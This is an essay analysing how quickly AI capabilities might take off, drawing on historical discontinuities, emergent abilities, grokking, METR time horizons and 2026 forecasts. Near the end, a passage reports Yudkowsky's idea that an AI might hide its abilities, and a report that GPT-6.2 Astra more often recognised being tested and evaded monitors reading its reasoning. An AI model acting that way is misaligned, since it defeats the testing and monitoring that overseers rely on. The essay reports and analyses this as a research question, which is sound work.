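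AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one large jump, and 12 of those 15 had one that was also robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses why each of them might have happened.

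| Event | What jumped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear, but it began a burst of pyramid building |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | One engineer's ambition, with too little demand |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A new cable replaced ships again after the first had failed |
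| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Probably Germany's wish to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Planes already faster than ships gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Possibly a new theory of design and an unusually valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
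| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | A missile must be very fast to travel that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | A new class of materials |

The telegraph most closely matches the example in which parts multiply, because a cable with a gap carries no messages. In 1865 a cable broke after a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The end sank, and all that cable was useless until people could complete the connection. Even a finished cable was a great improvement only for short messages. The first one was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

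Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because they couldn't fly far enough. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, all the earlier gains in speed counted at once, and the record speed rose to about four times that of the fastest regular passenger liner. Grace notes that people could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets improve faster than planes. Someone who measures the parts separately can therefore sometimes predict a jump caused by the last part.

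The study also gives Christiano some support. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends for features that are useful but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 that measured roughly how well a product did its job. If the 15 trends with large jumps were scattered at random among the 38, the chance that none of those six had one would be about 4%. But six trends is a small sample, and the groupings were rather loose. The researchers also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

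Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Chess program ratings rose smoothly. In image recognition, the 2012 neural network AlexNet was an important advance, but it was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Measuring jumps in years makes this weaker evidence than it looks, because AI improves so much in a year. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, a thousandfold improvement overnight would be ten doublings, or five years of progress, and wouldn't qualify as a jump even on the ten-year standard. A modest improvement on a graph can also have large practical effects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that the Transformer wasn't such a big improvement over competing designs when researchers plotted the results, but AI systems still became qualitatively more useful.

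Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For superconductors, the record temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. She warns that the pattern was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds for AI, a component that suddenly made systems more capable might also make further easy improvements possible.

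### Byrnes's brain-like method

Byrnes thinks the missing component is a whole method of learning. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revives an older scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The scenario originally relied on recursive self-improvement, but Byrnes argues that a new learning method could cause a similarly sharp rise without it.

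He starts from the human brain, which proves that some method can learn science, business and engineering without copying a finished expert. He thinks AI researchers haven't found this method yet, and that it is fairly simple compared with everything it can learn. Today's language models became useful early because they imitate huge amounts of human writing. A method that learned more like the brain wouldn't have that head start, so its early versions might play simple games badly and attract little attention. By the time it worked well enough to matter, most of the difficult research would be done, and its developers could make it faster, enlarge it or run many copies.

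In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes told the podcast host Liron Shapira that getting from an early version of such a system to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of work. By that estimate, 30 researchers could do it in a year without any help from AI, or 120 could do it in three months if they divided the work perfectly.

The claim about computing power is plausible, though hard to check. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, or roughly 4,400 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses that much in under three minutes. Computer chips may need far more energy than brains to do the same work, and evolution gave the brain considerable structure before it learned anything. Still, the gap is large enough that a method as efficient as the brain's could probably run on computers that many organisations already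 have.

The claim that very little research separates weak systems from superhuman ones has less support. The brain shows that a powerful method exists, but it does not show that early versions of that method must be nearly useless or that the final improvements are easy. A brain-like system might have several weaknesses that its developers could discover only one at a time. Training and testing it could also take months, even if the design needed few changes.

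Another objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable method by now. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier, but he gives the examples of wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the hands. These show that people can overlook simple ideas for years, but they don't make a neglected method of general intelligence very likely, because far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are trying to improve AI. Byrnes's argument is stronger if most AI researchers are working on language models and few are looking for an alternative.

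Byrnes also expects language models to reach a plateau. If they don't, very capable AI systems will already exist when the new method arrives. They might help to discover it, and its lead over them will be smaller. The 2026 evidence shows no plateau so far, and Claude has improved a great deal at Anthropic's training-code task. However, that task is scored automatically, and Byrnes's doubts mainly concern fields where AI systems would have to judge their own ideas.

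### Memory and continual learning

A less radical proposal is that language models need better long-term memory and continual learning. Long-term memory would let a system keep facts and experiences after a job ends. Continual learning would let it improve its skills as it worked, without being retrained. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that problems with both may be holding AI back in a way that never affected humans, and that something might "click" when developers fix them.

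To see what such a fix could do, suppose an AI agent learns one unit of useful knowledge from each job but keeps only a fraction f of its knowledge when it starts the next one. At the end of job n, it has (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) units.

| Fraction kept (f) | After 1 job | After 10 jobs | After 100 jobs | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
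| 0.99 | 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |

All the agents know the same amount after one job, because even a perfect memory starts out empty. Better memory therefore makes agents accumulate knowledge faster without immediately raising how much they know. The effect rises steeply as f approaches 1. Raising f from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the eventual limit ten times higher, but the full difference takes hundreds of jobs to appear.

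A company could shorten the wait by pooling what many copies learn. If 1,000 copies each did one job a day and the company could combine their lessons, every copy would gain 1,000 jobs' worth of experience daily. The result would look like a jump to a customer who used the system once a month. The company would need a way to merge the lessons without spreading mistakes or damaging older skills, which may be as hard as getting one copy to learn.

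Developers have already added partial substitutes for memory. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at a time, and in 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million. Agents can write notes and read them later, and developers can use records of one model's work to train the next. Each of these methods provides some of the benefits of learning from experience, though none reproduces the way a person does it.

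The evidence from 2026 is indirect, but it fits this gradual picture. Current language models generally can't change their permanent knowledge while they work, yet by OpenAI's account, its AI research intern can already do tasks that would take a skilled person days. If everything else depended on updating permanent knowledge, these systems should have been nearly useless at such long jobs. The company's agents still often need human help, and better memory might reduce that need.

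These results don't show whether AI systems get better at one job because of what they learned in the last. A more direct test would be to give an agent 100 related jobs in a row, then repeat the series with its memory wiped before each job. If developers are adding continual learning gradually, the difference in performance between the two series should grow from one model to the next. If continual learning arrives all at once, several models should show little difference before one shows a large one. Testers could miss the jump if they give each model only unrelated jobs.

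## Sudden abilities from gradual gains

A steady rise in ability can have an abrupt effect even if nobody adds a missing part. This is clearest in long tasks where any mistake ruins the result.

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps, and each succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The whole job succeeds with probability p^100, which is 37% when p is 99% and 90% when p is 99.9%.

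| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | On 100 steps | On 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, it goes from almost never completing a 1,000-step job to succeeding more than a third of the time. A tester who looked only at single steps might miss how much this matters to a customer with jobs that long.

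An agent can also improve by repairing its mistakes. If it gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI systems can now do longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

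*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and gives dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design.

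These results suggested that larger models might gain abilities that nobody could predict from smaller ones. But the same ability could appear at different sizes in different models. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with 13 billion. Training on written instructions seemed to help only very large models, until other researchers made it work in smaller ones.

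*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden gains came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p⁵. The average number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls steadily as p rises.

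| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers with all five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden gains disappeared when they counted the errors in each answer instead of counting only perfect answers. Small tests had also missed some ability, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on 100 questions. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

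"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many such claims came. One rule gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that small models already gave correct answers a higher probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit could fully explain the sudden gains, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

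A multiple-choice score can also jump after a small improvement. If every question has two options and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51% on each, its score goes from 0 to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smooth underlying score crosses a fixed threshold. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a model crosses the threshold on some before others and its total score rises less abruptly.

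Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a harsh scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. But that rule may be the one that matters to a user, since a bank balance with one wrong digit is still wrong. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think their paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Du and colleagues in which abilities emerged once a model's error at predicting its training text fell to a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules.

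### Why identical training can give different results

Most graphs of emergent abilities show only one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which affects a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The training used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

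At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share in the successful group mostly rose gradually with size. Suppose that share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, and that successful models score 90% while the others score zero. The average score then rises steadily from 9% to 81%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that something special happens at the third size.

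On this account, both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. Individual models either learn the skill or fail to, and Zhao and colleagues found these two groups even when they used a continuous measure of error. But the size at which a single series of models appears to jump depends partly on chance. The skill also required a minimum size, since successful models suddenly began to appear when the network reached three layers, though most models of that size still failed.

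Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in an existing language model, Qwen2.5, by repeatedly resetting its last layer and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies of the smaller version scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger version reliably scored about 25% or higher. This split is weaker evidence of a jump in ability, because the copies near zero had mainly failed to learn the answer format.

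*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when skills appear during training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability of the right answer jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took less than 1% of training. Its timing varied from run to run. Larger models acquired the skill earlier on average, and some small ones never did.

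The models had also changed internally. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of a text the model uses. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 important heads from just after the jump and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before it. This gave the earlier copy most of the new skill.

Overall ability seems to grow much more smoothly. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, reports that language modelling is largely stable across random seeds. The two results are compatible because, if a model learns 1,000 small skills at different moments, each can appear suddenly while adding only 0.1% to the total. A large jump in overall ability would require many skills to depend on the same change.

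### Grokking

Sometimes a network answers its training examples perfectly long before it can answer new ones, then quickly becomes good at the new ones too. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how it happens in a small network that does addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

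The process has three phases:

1. The network memorises the training sums. It soon gets all of them right but does badly on the others.
2. A general method forms gradually. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. It does this at five different frequencies, and the correct answer is the one on which they all agree. The test score stays low because the memorised answers interfere.
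3. The memorised answers fade away. Training includes a penalty for large parameters, which favours the more economical general method. After about 10,000 passes through the data, the test score rises to nearly 100%.

The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also measured how well the general method worked by itself and found that it improved continuously before the test score jumped, so most of the learning had already happened by then.

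Measures like this can't yet give much warning of unfamiliar abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually study the finished mechanism first, then look for signs of it in earlier copies of the network. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who could cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting parameters. The long delay therefore depends on how people train the network as well as on the task.

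With grokking, this network went from performing poorly on new sums to solving them almost perfectly. But it could only do clock addition, so the experiment shows that a sudden gain is possible without showing that general intelligence would arrive the same way.

### Induction heads

Induction heads affect the much broader skill of continuing patterns that have already appeared in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how language models learn to do this. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a story and "Ada" appears again later, two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Lovelace".

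The first head attaches to each word information about the word before it, so "Lovelace" now carries a marker for "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head, the induction head, finds the word with that marker and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The method also works on random sequences, so the model doesn't need to have seen the name in training. Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads also match words with similar meanings, including translations.

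Induction heads formed abruptly in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. An induction head works with an attention head in an earlier layer to continue repeated sequences in text. Neither head is much use for this without the other, which may explain why the improvement was so sudden. During the same period, the models gained most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by how much easier the 500th token was to predict than the 50th.

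In-context learning improved greatly, but the model's overall prediction error showed only a bump. Measured in-context learning then stayed constant for the rest of training. The evidence that induction heads caused the gain is stronger for small models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design in a way that shifted when the heads formed, the improvement shifted too. For large models, they had mainly correlations.

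In-context learning may matter beyond this measure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions an argument that many supposedly emergent abilities come from predictable improvements in in-context learning, combined with training to follow instructions. If so, induction heads are a small mechanism that helps with many tasks. But they are a poor candidate for the generality threshold, because language models had them for years and still could not do most jobs. If they formed after 5 billion tokens in a model trained on 10 trillion, they would appear 0.05% of the way through training.

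### A benchmark jump and a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which allows the fairest comparison between companies' models.

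A steep rise like this doesn't require a sudden change in ability. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 199, and 62.7% means odds of about 1.7 to 1. To rise that much in six months, the odds would have to multiply by about 2.6 each month. At that steady rate, the score would pass about 30% in late July, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on 24 July. Three results from different models can't prove that progress was smooth, but they show no sign of a break.

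The software around the model also matters. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation used a setup with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can use at one time. The 37-point gap therefore can't come from a change in the model. Better memory handling could explain some of it, as the missing-component hypothesis would predict.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen much more steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At these rates, the index would have gained only about 7 or 8 points while the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%.

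In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This was a change in the rate of growth rather than a sudden jump in level. However, the index averages many existing tests, so it could miss a sudden gain in an ability that few of them measure.

### What time horizons add

METR's time horizons are closer to the earlier example of a long job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating success to task length.

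If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, the 50% horizon works like a half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5).

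On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, less than a third of the ratio expected under a constant failure rate. The fact that an agent can often do a five-hour task is therefore weak evidence of how reliably it can do a one-hour task.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned his earlier suggestion that the failure rate is roughly constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that agents are most likely to fail near the start of a task. Hamilton's model gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

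0.5^((t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines during the task if k is smaller. The following table gives the 80% horizon for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

| Assumption | Ratio of 80% to 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| Typical AI agent (k ≈ 0.6) | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| METR's result for Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 27 minutes |
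| Typical human in METR's data (k ≈ 0.37) | 0.05 | 14 minutes |

Opus 4.5's two horizons seem to put it between other AI agents and people. This puzzled Ord because Hamilton's direct estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was close to the estimates for other agents. He suspected the data for a single model were too noisy. A declining failure rate also needn't mean that agents become more careful. If some tasks of the same length are much harder than others, agents will tend to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks they are still working on later will mostly be easier.

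This makes the effect of steady progress less abrupt. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and an agent's 50% horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every four months. The horizon would reach 40 hours after a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024.

| Month | 50% horizon | Success on the 40-hour job if k = 1 | If k = 0.6 |
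|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 0.4% | 9% |
| 4 | 10 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 12 | 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 80 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 20 | 160 hours | 84% | 74% |
| 24 | 320 hours | 92% | 82% |

If the failure rate is constant, success rises from almost nothing to 50% in a year. With the value of k measured for AI agents, success rises more slowly and starts from a level that a careful tester would notice. The calculation with 100 equally reliable steps therefore probably exaggerates how suddenly agents become able to do long jobs.

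These measurements have serious limits. METR's original tasks all involved software or research and took people at most 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its 2026 result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours". In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new set of tasks. Most estimates changed but stayed within the earlier margins of error.

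Very high reliability is even harder to measure. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the 99% horizon. So nobody can tell from these data when AI systems will reach that level of reliability, which much useful work needs.

### When steady gains change what people do

Current AI systems show sudden changes in particular abilities, such as in-context learning early in training, but broad measures show no jump in general ability. Many sudden changes in scores have ordinary explanations, including strict scoring rules, random variation between training runs and better software around the model. Thresholds in usefulness are easier to find because people have to decide whether to use a system at all.

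Suppose a manager can let an AI agent try the 40-hour job from the earlier example first. Someone needs 6 hours to check the result, and a person does the whole job if the agent has failed. On average, this saves 40 hours times the agent's chance of success, minus the 6 hours of checking. With k at 0.6, the company loses about 2 hours per job at month 0, saves about 2 at month 4, and saves about 27 by month 24. A sensible manager would therefore go from never using the agent to always using it within the first four months, even though the benefit grows gradually over the whole period.

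Competition can produce a sharper change. AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, shocked many people, but If Anyone Builds It notes that researchers could later plot the improvement in AI methods leading up to it. On the usual rating scale for games such as chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of games and has less than a 1% chance of winning a best-of-five match. The chance of winning the match is 50% when the ratings are equal and over 99% when the player is 400 points ahead. A program that steadily gained 100 points a month would therefore go from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory in eight months.

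## What each threshold implies for takeoff

The table below compares the different kinds of takeoff that the candidate thresholds would produce. It treats a change in individual minds and a change in how knowledge accumulates as separate candidates. The durations are rough judgements, since nobody has seen an AI system cross any of these thresholds.

| Candidate | Jump in level or change in rate | Likely duration | Dependence on computing power | Advance signs | Could one developer pull far ahead? |
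|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining research loop | Change in rate | Months to years | High | Research speeds up as AI does more of it | Yes, if growth keeps accelerating |
| General ability in individual minds | Jump in level | One training run | High if it takes size, low if it takes a new design | Few | Yes, until rivals copy it |
| Accumulated learning | Change in rate | A year or more | Moderate | Agents improve with experience | Yes, if it keeps the lessons private |
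| Missing component | Jump in level | Days to months | Low if spare computers exist | Other parts improve separately | Yes, perhaps briefly |
| Steady gains that meet a task's demands | Jump in use | Months per task, years overall | Follows general growth in computing | Success rates rise beforehand | Probably not |

A shortage of computers could slow a research loop at any stage. Whether the leading developer's advantage widens depends on how the loop grows. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited an analysis that put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If two developers follow the same curve seven months apart, steady exponential growth, as in the earlier example, keeps the leader's software about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. In the accelerating example, that ratio rises from 1.4 in year 2 to 3.6 in year 8 and 10 in year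 9. If growth slows, the ratio shrinks.

General ability in an individual mind might appear during one training run, and the developer might learn of it only by testing the finished model. If the ability came from the model's size, rivals would need equally large computers to match it. If it came from a new design, it could spread faster, because a departing employee can take the idea to a rival.

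Takeoff through accumulated learning would take longer because agents have to learn by doing jobs, and companies with more customers would have more jobs for them to learn from. Takeoff from adding a missing component could come much sooner if its developer had spare computers, though gains in the other components might give people some warning.

Steady gains in reliability would produce many small jumps in use, because preparing a tax return and designing a bridge require different levels of reliability. A rival seven months behind would normally reach each level about seven months later.

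### Three orders of events

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom marks two points on the path of a takeoff. At the human baseline, a system matches an ordinary adult's intellectual abilities. At the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. His diagram puts the baseline before the crossover, but a system could reach them in the opposite order.

**Generality first.** Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers discovers how to make an AI system as capable as one of them, and has enough computers to run 99,000 copies. Its research labour grows 100-fold. Under the two middle values used earlier for how well labour can replace computing power, research becomes about four to six times as fast. The AI's ability jumps before the rate of progress rises, and the crossover follows soon after the human baseline. Someone tracking AI's share of research might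 have seen low figures until the month of the discovery.

If automated research comes first, the crossover could come before the baseline, with AI systems doing most AI research while they still lack some general ability. Suppose people alone would need another 20 years to find the missing component. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays constant, the search takes ten years. If the pace starts at today's level and doubles every year, it takes just under four. Both estimates assume that AI speeds up the research needed to find that component. Systems that make training code faster, for example, might not bring the discovery any closer.

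This order would give people years of notice that research was accelerating, but little idea of when the jump would come. The jump could also be larger than in the first order, because the company would have more computers and better software ready for the new component.

If there is no sharp threshold, AI systems gradually take over more work, including research, and progress accelerates throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The post compares this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

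A gradual, or "slow", takeoff can reach the human baseline sooner than an abrupt one because AI speeds up research along the way. If ten years of research remain at the current pace, the baseline is ten years away if AI doesn't help until the end, but only five if AI doubles the average pace.

Recent evidence from Anthropic fits the beginning of either the second or the third order. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated the company was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, adds that METR warned that AI can't yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions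 to the essential stages of training.

Much of this depends on trusting METR's judgement. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before a planned stock-market listing. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Even if it is right, a pace that doubles and then stays constant does not require a self-sustaining loop.

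### Christiano's test

Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and he predicted that this would happen. World output currently doubles about every 25 years.

The test can separate two very similar futures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and AI output triples every year. The table below compares that case with one in which AI output quadruples every year. Human output grows by 3% a year and reaches 100 in year 4.

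| Year | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, quadrupling | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 0.2 | 89 |
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 0.8 | 92 |
| 2 | 11 | 105 | 3 | 97 |
| 3 | 32 | 129 | 12 | 109 |
| 4 | 97 | 197 | 49 | 149 |
| 5 | 291 | 394 | 194 | 297 |

World output doubles during year 5 in both cases. In the first, it has already risen 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. In the second, it has risen only 1.7-fold, so takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is growth in AI output of about 3.2-fold a year. Neither case contains a jump.

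A reply on the same page, apparently by Christiano, raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability is on borderline cases, with less than 10% on more abrupt scenarios. The reply also notes that people and AI systems will probably produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which makes a slow takeoff more likely.

A takeoff inside a laboratory could also go undetected in world output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* explains that Yudkowsky expects regulation to delay products such as self-driving cars, while an AI company can use a new system internally without waiting. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues against using economic growth as a proxy for takeoff speed. The test is useful for judging how much time the wider economy has to adjust, but no one could rely on it as a warning that a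 research loop had passed its threshold.

Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them. Current systems don't show such a plan, but they do make testing harder. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

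### What the 2026 forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones in AI ability instead of world output. One milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another, the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

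AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for the second milestone also moved earlier, by about a year and a half. In August the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

The August update includes a simple model of how much AI speeds up coding. If AI speeds up coding by a factor of u, the gain over working without AI is u − 1, which the model assumes doubles at a constant interval. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is 2 now, the gain doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The following table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

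| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone requires a 32-fold speed-up | 25 | September 2028 |
| AI currently speeds up coding by only 4% | 44 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the final requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present speed-up matters more, and Kokotajlo treats 4% as roughly the lower bound for it. The group also tried extrapolating time horizons and company revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and could have made related mistakes.

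The arrival date of the Automated Coder is important to someone who expects a research loop to drive takeoff, though automating coding alone may not complete that loop. The group therefore models research judgement separately. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. The August model also includes the training needed to apply software improvements, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

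If takeoff needs a missing component, the same forecast is much less informative about when takeoff will begin. Halstead gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder will exist by January 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that this milestone is enough for takeoff, and a 40% chance that takeoff instead needs an unrelated discovery that has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that takeoff has begun by January 2030 is then about 42%. If takeoff does depend on the discovery, it could also begin before any automated coder exists, for example in 2027.

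The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a government restriction or a voluntary pause delayed the milestones, the forecast of technical progress could still be right.

### What people should prepare

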